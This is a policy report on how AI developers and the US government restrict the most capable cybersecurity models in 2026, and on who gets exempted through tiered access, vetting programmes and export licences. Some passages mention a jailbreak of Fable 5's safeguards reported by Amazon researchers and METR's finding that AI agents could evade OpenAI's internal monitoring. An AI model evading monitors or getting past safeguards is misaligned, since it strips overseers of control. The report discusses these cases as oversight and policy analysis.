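# Who gets exempted from restrictions on the most capable AI models

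## How a model can be restricted, and the kinds of exemption

On 26 June 2026 the US government allowed the AI developer Anthropic to supply its Claude Mythos 5 model to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The public could not use the model, and governments and companies abroad did not know when they would get access.

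A restriction is any rule by which a developer or a government keeps some people from using a model or from using all of its abilities. An exemption lifts a restriction for a named person, a class of user, a purpose or a kind of model. Restrictions nearly always come with exemptions. A developer that withholds a model still needs its own engineers to work on it, and if the fear is that criminals will use the model to break into computers, the people who defend those computers have an obvious claim to use it first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) observes that policymakers now spend less effort on whether a model should exist than on who may use it, under what conditions and for what purposes.

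### What can be restricted

The most important restriction is on access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their leading models on their own or a cloud company's computers, and customers send requests over the internet, an arrangement called hosted access. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a host can watch how people use the model, limit how fast they use it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The host loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

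Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. People who download a model can remove its safety training at little cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing. A developer can open hosted access for a month and close it if things go badly, but it can't withdraw weights once they are published.

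A developer can also restrict particular abilities and keep the rest of the model publicly available. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Giving different groups different models, abilities or release dates is called tiered access.

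A developer can restrict access even further, to a single task. In August Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot send the model their own requests. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model.

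The mildest restriction is a delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 partners the US government had approved, with broad access to come later.

### Who restricts

A developer can restrict its own model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and would supply the model to selected organisations that maintain critical software. An executive agency can restrict a model by order. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented because it covered access to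 a model as well as the model itself. A legislature can set terms by statute, as the European Union did in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

These routes differ in speed and in how much warning they give. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the Commerce order at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply immediately, and the order contained no details of the security concern. A statute can take years to pass, but the people it binds can read it before it takes effect. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear, public rules.

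It can be hard to say who restricted a model. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI limited Sol at the Trump administration's request, after an executive order that described developers' participation as voluntary. By July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, was describing a shift of power over customer lists from the companies to the government.

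### Why the same ability serves attackers and defenders

Most of the exemptions of 2026 concern models that are good at finding flaws in software. Large programs contain mistakes, and those that let an outsider read private records or take over a machine are called vulnerabilities. A defender who finds one writes a patch to correct the program, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Both find vulnerabilities by reading the code, guessing where it goes wrong and running something to confirm the guess, which may well mean writing a small exploit. A model that does this well has done the hardest part of the job for either of them.

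Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it, but someone else could have used the same discovery to attack those machines. Turning a known flaw into a working attack has also become quick. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

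The June dispute over Fable 5 shows how little a request reveals about the person making it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify vulnerabilities, and US officials treated this as a jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards. Anthropic replied that the same technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often.

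It is unsettled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI and concludes that no single answer covers them. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the newest models reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours, which could speed up both repairs and attacks.

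A software fix protects a system only after someone installs it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that attackers have direct financial or strategic motives and fewer obstacles to using AI, while many defenders lack money and expertise. Hospitals and utilities also need their systems running all day, so they cannot keep stopping them to install fixes. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt favour differential access, which means shaping who can use the most capable models so that defenders get ahead of attackers, and this is the main argument for exemptions.

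### Four kinds of exemption

An exemption **by identity** goes to those named on a list. This lets the gatekeeper check each organisation, hold it to account and remove it if necessary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick released Mythos 5 this way. He kept the controls on everyone he had not approved and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

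A place on such a list is valuable, which invites lobbying. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Insiders may also understand the rules better than outsiders. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that large companies had read the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing models, while open-source developers largely had not. A longer list is also less safe, because a thief can target the member with the weakest security. US officials worried that one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China.

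When exemptions are granted **by purpose**, the gatekeeper admits anyone with an acceptable reason, including applicants nobody would have thought to put on a list. Anthropic offers its later model Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists who apply, and since October 2026 its Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access for security professionals.

An exemption by purpose relies on what applicants say they will do, and they can lie. Even an honest applicant can drift from testing its own network to testing a client's and then to probing an adversary's, while still calling the work "defence". The gatekeeper can respond by vetting the applicant, which turns the exemption back into one by identity, or by monitoring what the applicant does. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models partly for that reason. Toh and Jain would add a rule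 for classifying models, under which a harmless declared purpose should never move a highly capable model into a more open tier.

A model can be restricted **by time**, so that some users get it early and the rest get it later. Those who wait can accept this more easily than a permanent refusal, but the head start helps only if people use it well. A commentary in Lawfare compares such a delay to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but still ended in a wave of deaths because the vaccines were weaker and too few old people had taken them.

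The head start can also be short. Fable 5 came out publicly nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, so rivals can end the period of exclusive use before the defenders have finished. The opposite risk is that a temporary queue becomes permanent. OpenAI said that having the government approve Sol's first customers should not become the long-term default.

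A rule can exempt whole classes of model, such as those from small developers or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such an exemption is a carve-out when a legislature writes it into the scope of a law, so that the law never applies to those models. Nobody has to apply for a carve-out, and no official can refuse it. A class may be exempted to spare small firms the cost of compliance, or because restricting it is impossible. Reddie points out that open-weight models have so far escaped a US export licensing requirement because no one can contain a model's spread after publication. The Commerce Department does not currently enforce that requirement.

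Exemptions of this kind become less effective over time. A developer can design a product to fall just inside the exempt class, and a model below the threshold this year may do what only models above it could do before. Toh and Jain warn that the amount of computing used in training is a coarse measure of ability, and that the link between the two changes as training methods improve. When Anthropic tested the flaws in the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, could identify them too. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the flaws were minor, but on those tasks at least, the restriction on Fable 5 provided no protection.

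### Four applicants for one model

Suppose an American developer has a model as good at finding flaws as Mythos 5, and four applicants ask for it: a large US bank, the defence ministry of an allied country, a university researcher who studies software security, and a hospital in a country with no special ties to Washington. The table shows the likely result under each kind of exemption. In the last column, the applicant takes an exempt open-weight model instead of the restricted one.

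| Applicant | By identity | By purpose | By time | By kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US bank | Probably on the list | Qualifies by defending its own systems | Among the first | Has the staff to run it, but wants something stronger |
| Allied defence ministry | Depends on relations with Washington | Qualifies for defence, but may also attack | Early, if its government bargains well | No foreign supplier can cut it off |
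| University researcher | Usually absent, since lists name organisations | Qualifies if research counts | Late | Can study the weights directly |
| Foreign hospital | Probably absent | Has a strong claim | Last | Free to download, with few staff to run it |

The bank has a strong case under every kind of exemption, and JPMorganChase was indeed among the launch partners for Mythos Preview. The ministry's case is less certain. NATO reportedly received access in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026), but the approvals of 26 June covered US institutions and left allied governments waiting. Purpose is also a poor test for a ministry, because the same ministry may defend its own networks and break into other people's, and may keep both secret.

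Researchers may be the applicants best able to tell others how dangerous a model is, and still get poor access to it. Even the outside evaluators whom developers invite often get limited access and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026). Researchers can get complete access to an open-weight model instead, but findings about it may not hold for the restricted one.

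The hospital has the poorest chance of getting access, although its purpose is the most innocent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described how British and EU bodies were offered access while the rest of the world was excluded. The exclusion is not total, because Anthropic's June expansion added healthcare organisations and reached more than fifteen countries. But if the hospital must wait for general release, it gets the tool at the same time as its attackers, and has to keep its wards open while using it. It might do better with a security product that runs the restricted model in the background and delivers only repairs. Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into such products in August. The hospital would then have some of the protection without the model, but it would depend on a foreign supplier and on a foreign government that could cut that supplier off.

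Whether the developer should grant any of the four requests depends on three questions. Does the exemption spread the capability to more people who might leak, lose or misuse it? Does it concentrate power by giving the bank or the ministry an ability that its competitors, customers or citizens lack? And is it legitimate, meaning that someone with the authority to decide did so under rules that the hospital could read and contest?

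## How developers choose who may use a restricted model

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, proposed in the paper *Structured Access* that developers host their models and give users only the abilities that are safe to share, instead of publishing the models or keeping them secret. Hosted access has since become the normal way to sell a leading model. With the restricted models of 2026, developers also decide what the interface will do based on who is using it.

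### The developer's own staff

A developer's employees get the first exemption, often before anyone outside knows the model exists. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. They found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Until these were fixed, Anthropic's staff knew ways to break into much of the world's software. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many of the vulnerabilities, which let it prove later what it had found without revealing the details now.

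OpenAI's researchers did similar work with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security research. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), they found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages, and an attacker could have combined them. They told Google, which issued a fix. They also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system.

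The company writes the rules for its own staff and enforces them itself. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. Enforcement has had gaps. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor AI agents working inside the company. It reported in October that agents could evade the system in several ways, and that when the test began OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning of its strongest models.

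Staff may become the only exempted group for some models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use prevents misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the model, or it could act in ways its developer did not intend. Outside defenders would also lose the head start over attackers that early access gives them.

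### Anthropic's move from a guest list to an application form

Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of Mythos Preview. Eleven organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three makers of devices and chips (Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia), three network and security firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

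In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, saying it had chosen those for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations also had to meet security requirements before getting access. The criterion favours organisations that write widely used software over those that only run it. A single hospital would not qualify, though it would benefit if its suppliers did. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how it had applied the criterion. Press reports identified a few, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE.

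A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users. Releasing both meant it no longer had to withhold a whole model because of one dangerous ability. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would block some legitimate security work. Any defender whose work was blocked now had a reason to seek an exemption to use Mythos 5. The US licence order of 12 June then interrupted access until Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos for selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

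In October Anthropic replaced the guest list with an application form. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged Glasswing with an older scheme, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Applicants now choose one of three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest, where Anthropic vets each organisation together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic sets these terms:

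| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
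| Main checks | Photo ID or business registration, multi-factor login | Evidence of skill, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Proof of authority to test such systems, background checks, review with the US government |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The biggest difference is between Defense Access and Red Team Access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. An individual researcher can therefore pass Anthropic's checks in about two days but gains little of the ability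 the company restricts. This limits both the damage a researcher who lied on the form could do and the work an honest researcher can do.

Anthropic's staff review activity that automated systems have flagged. Some organisations are exempt from the usual data retention and can use the models internally without Anthropic keeping a record. Anthropic forbids some uses at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. A member that wants to use a model on behalf of its own customers needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic will approve a service in which the member's staff run the model and deliver only finished work, but it does not yet approve products that let customers send the model their own requests.

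A member organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. It can also be removed for serving customers without approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. A refused applicant can still use the public models and may apply again after seven days.

The programme has included Mythos 5.2 since November. Anthropic released it on the 9th alongside Fable 5.2 and describes the two as the same underlying model. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview was to cost after the free credits. Exemptions have also become specific to a field. Users approved for security work are still subject to the biology safeguards, and life scientists apply through a separate programme.

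### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it described as a framework based on identity and trust. In June it offered vetted defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI reported that this model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The restricted model was only slightly more capable, and much of its value to defenders was that it refused fewer requests.

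OpenAI reorganised access in August under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. It normally filters requests to its models and trains the models to refuse certain requests. Blue removes the filters for approved users of general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gives them a model that OpenAI has also trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for users with Red. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had drawn complaints from security researchers, completed 57.3%. OpenAI wrote the test and chose requests that its public model would refuse, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defence despite the 2.0%. The result is nevertheless consistent with Anthropic's.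 Both companies give the lower tier to individuals and keep most of the offensive ability for organisations.

Applicants must verify their identity and declare that their work is lawful and authorised, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal. OpenAI weighs the applicant's intended use, the risk, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor gives OpenAI wide discretion and probably helps large applicants. Members may not resell access. Security firms that want to serve clients use a separate partner programme, which lets approved companies build the restricted models into their products and services.

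OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had just delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. By late November, members with Blue approval got looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but needed Red approval for GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval beyond Red.

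Google started later, in July, when Google DeepMind (2026) reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had not published selection criteria at that point. The Fairwind Program followed in September, with more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others depend on, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

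Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes checks on each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Applicants apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those who are not yet Cloud customers to its sign-up pages. Members may give access only to their internal security teams and must track which employees use the model.

### What early access achieved

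A month into Glasswing, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is the most useful because it covers one product, counts repairs and comes with a comparison. However, Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

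By October the total had grown to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, which partners found between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. Anthropic has so far rated more than 33,000 of these as high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey behind their total, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check the survey or the multiplier. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch flaws in their own software without those flaws appearing in Anthropic's public records. Anthropic has given no matching total for flaws repaired.

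The open-source results are easier to examine because Anthropic publishes a running record of them. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 findings. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and maintainers had released fixes for 629, about one in eight of those reported to them and fewer than one in fifty of all the findings.

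VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes. KIberblick compared the two counts and found that VulnCheck had included only entries marked "fixed", while the count of 629 also includes fixes from maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has its own commercial interest, but it is right to be wary of the 94.2% figure. That figure covers only a sixth of the findings and counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, as valid.

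The models also overstate how serious the flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. According to Anthropic's figures from May, people reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed the rating for 62.4%.

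Early access is meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers learn of them. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had overstated the danger. The finding doesn't support that conclusion, because the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws first.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objected that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it. His first complaint is hard to reconcile with outside tests. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. His second complaint still applies to the partners' results.

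Access to the strongest model may matter less than the capacity to fix vulnerabilities. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. At about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The two figures cover different ranges of severity, but Anthropic plausibly attributes the gap to the fact that the businesses were fixing their own code, while the open-source fixes mostly depended on volunteers.

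### What small defenders received

Open-source maintainers mostly received reports of flaws to fix. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five findings that Mythos had labelled confirmed, and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers rejected 19 of a later batch of 34, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many from all sources.

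Anthropic has offered free regular scans to open-source projects since October. Projects can choose to get the results before anyone has checked them, and they have been sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking onto maintainers. But the projects chose this option, and a maintainer who knows the code may dismiss a false alarm faster than an outside firm.

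Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations in April. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in credits for using Claude rather than cash. Hoodline (2026) reported a further $15 million in credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments. Credits help projects that have people to run the model and review its patches, but they do little for a project whose only maintainer has no spare time.

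Other schemes provide people to help with security. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI's Patch the Planet brings in security firms and researchers to work with maintainers on fixes. Google's charitable arm has given $36 million to 35 clinics, which have provided free hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Anthropic now sends engineers to work on site with operators of critical infrastructure. When it announced this in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

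### Whether developers should be the ones to choose

Developers can act quickly. Anthropic went from about 50 hand-picked organisations to an open application process in six months, while a public agency would have needed a legal mandate and new staff before it could admit anyone. Acting quickly led to vague standards, as with Google's first restricted model. But the standards have become more specific with each round, so some of the vagueness probably came from starting early.

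Developers also know their models best. They can measure what each access tier allows users to do, watch for misuse and change a safeguard the same day. This knowledge helps less in deciding which water company or telephone network most needs protection. The US government helps Anthropic with the most sensitive applicants, which provides some of the knowledge Anthropic lacks but gives one government a say over a private company's customers.

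Commercial interest is the main reason to distrust developers' choices. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities from criminals, as both companies consider selling shares to the public. Three of Glasswing's launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. But an impartial judge would have picked those three too, because so many people depend on their software. OpenAI also says that no purchase or contract guarantees access to Daybreak. Favouritism would show up in closer cases, for instance if only one of two rival security firms got access. Outsiders can't look for such cases while Anthropic keeps most of the names secret.

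A refused applicant can appeal only to the company that refused it. An applicant that Anthropic rejects can still try OpenAI or Google, which helps if Anthropic has misjudged it. This option helps a small firm with no accreditation or published record much less, because all three companies look for similar evidence. The stakes are also higher than when most companies turn a customer away, since Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing, but in December Anthropic was still the one deciding who got access.

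## Export licences that sort users by nationality

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its two newest models. The Commerce Department did this by requiring an export licence, which companies normally need for goods, software or technical documents that leave the country. Its first order treated Americans differently from everyone else. Two weeks later, an exemption for organisations on a government list gave some foreigners access that many Americans still lacked.

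### From launch to shutdown

Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to a Washington Post account cited in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then added about 50 more without promptly telling anyone. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* reports that the administration had approved the first list and began considering export controls when Anthropic took several days to name the additions. This account comes from anonymous White House officials, who needed to justify the government's order.

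After the launch, Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In the 24 hours before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Politico account summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration wanted Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and that Amodei resisted.

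Lutnick's letter arrived on the evening of 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic supplied either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in California, and some of Anthropic's staff.

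*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes how Anthropic could apply for licences through Commerce's online portal, so the rule was not formally a ban. But Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a process built for one shipment or customer at a time could not handle that many. Anthropic also had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in. It shut both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the rule did not target.

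Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told other companies to assess whether they needed ways to check their AI users' nationality. Checking passports would not be enough, because a Chinese citizen with a green card counts as an American for this purpose and a British citizen on a work visa does not.

Anthropic had earlier given Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, and a few of them kept access through the shutdown, including Cisco and Dragos, which secures industrial systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Cisco and Dragos are American companies, and neither the strength of ENISA's defences nor the importance of its work explains the difference in treatment.

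### Two accounts of the danger

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the case was that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the failure gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In its letter, the government warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no facts to support the warning.

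Anthropic replied that the reported technique was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved its release. More than 80 security executives and experts soon signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order, and the number later passed 100. They included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The signatories agreed that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but wrote that these models "are not uniquely good" at this.

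Amazon's involvement helps the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* puts Amazon's total stake in Anthropic at about $13 billion, and an investor of that size has little reason to raise a false alarm about the company's main product. But Amazon's warning was about the safeguards, and Anthropic has the better evidence on how much damage an attacker could do after getting past them. It ran the tasks in Amazon's report on older and weaker models. According to Anthropic, every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, but it named the models, including several made by competitors, so others could repeat the work.

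Anthropic also reports that Commerce's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is right, Commerce ordered an emergency control over safeguards that its own specialists rated highly. Anthropic may still have been wrong to refuse the request, because a voluntary pause of a few days, while both sides studied the report, would probably have harmed its customers less than the shutdown did.

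The two sides had no common scale for how bad a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must add, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Sacks's description implies a high score. With a shared scale, officials would have known which test to run before they sent the letter, although the scale would not have settled the disagreement.

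### How using a model became an export

The US Commerce Department controls civilian technology with military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and grants the licences. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check their products against it. The bureau can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed letter", that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that precedes most regulations.

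According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular customers in China. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it identified no suspect customer and applied to every foreigner in the world.

One of the two legal provisions the letter cited, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice that they believed the section requires. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo,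 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

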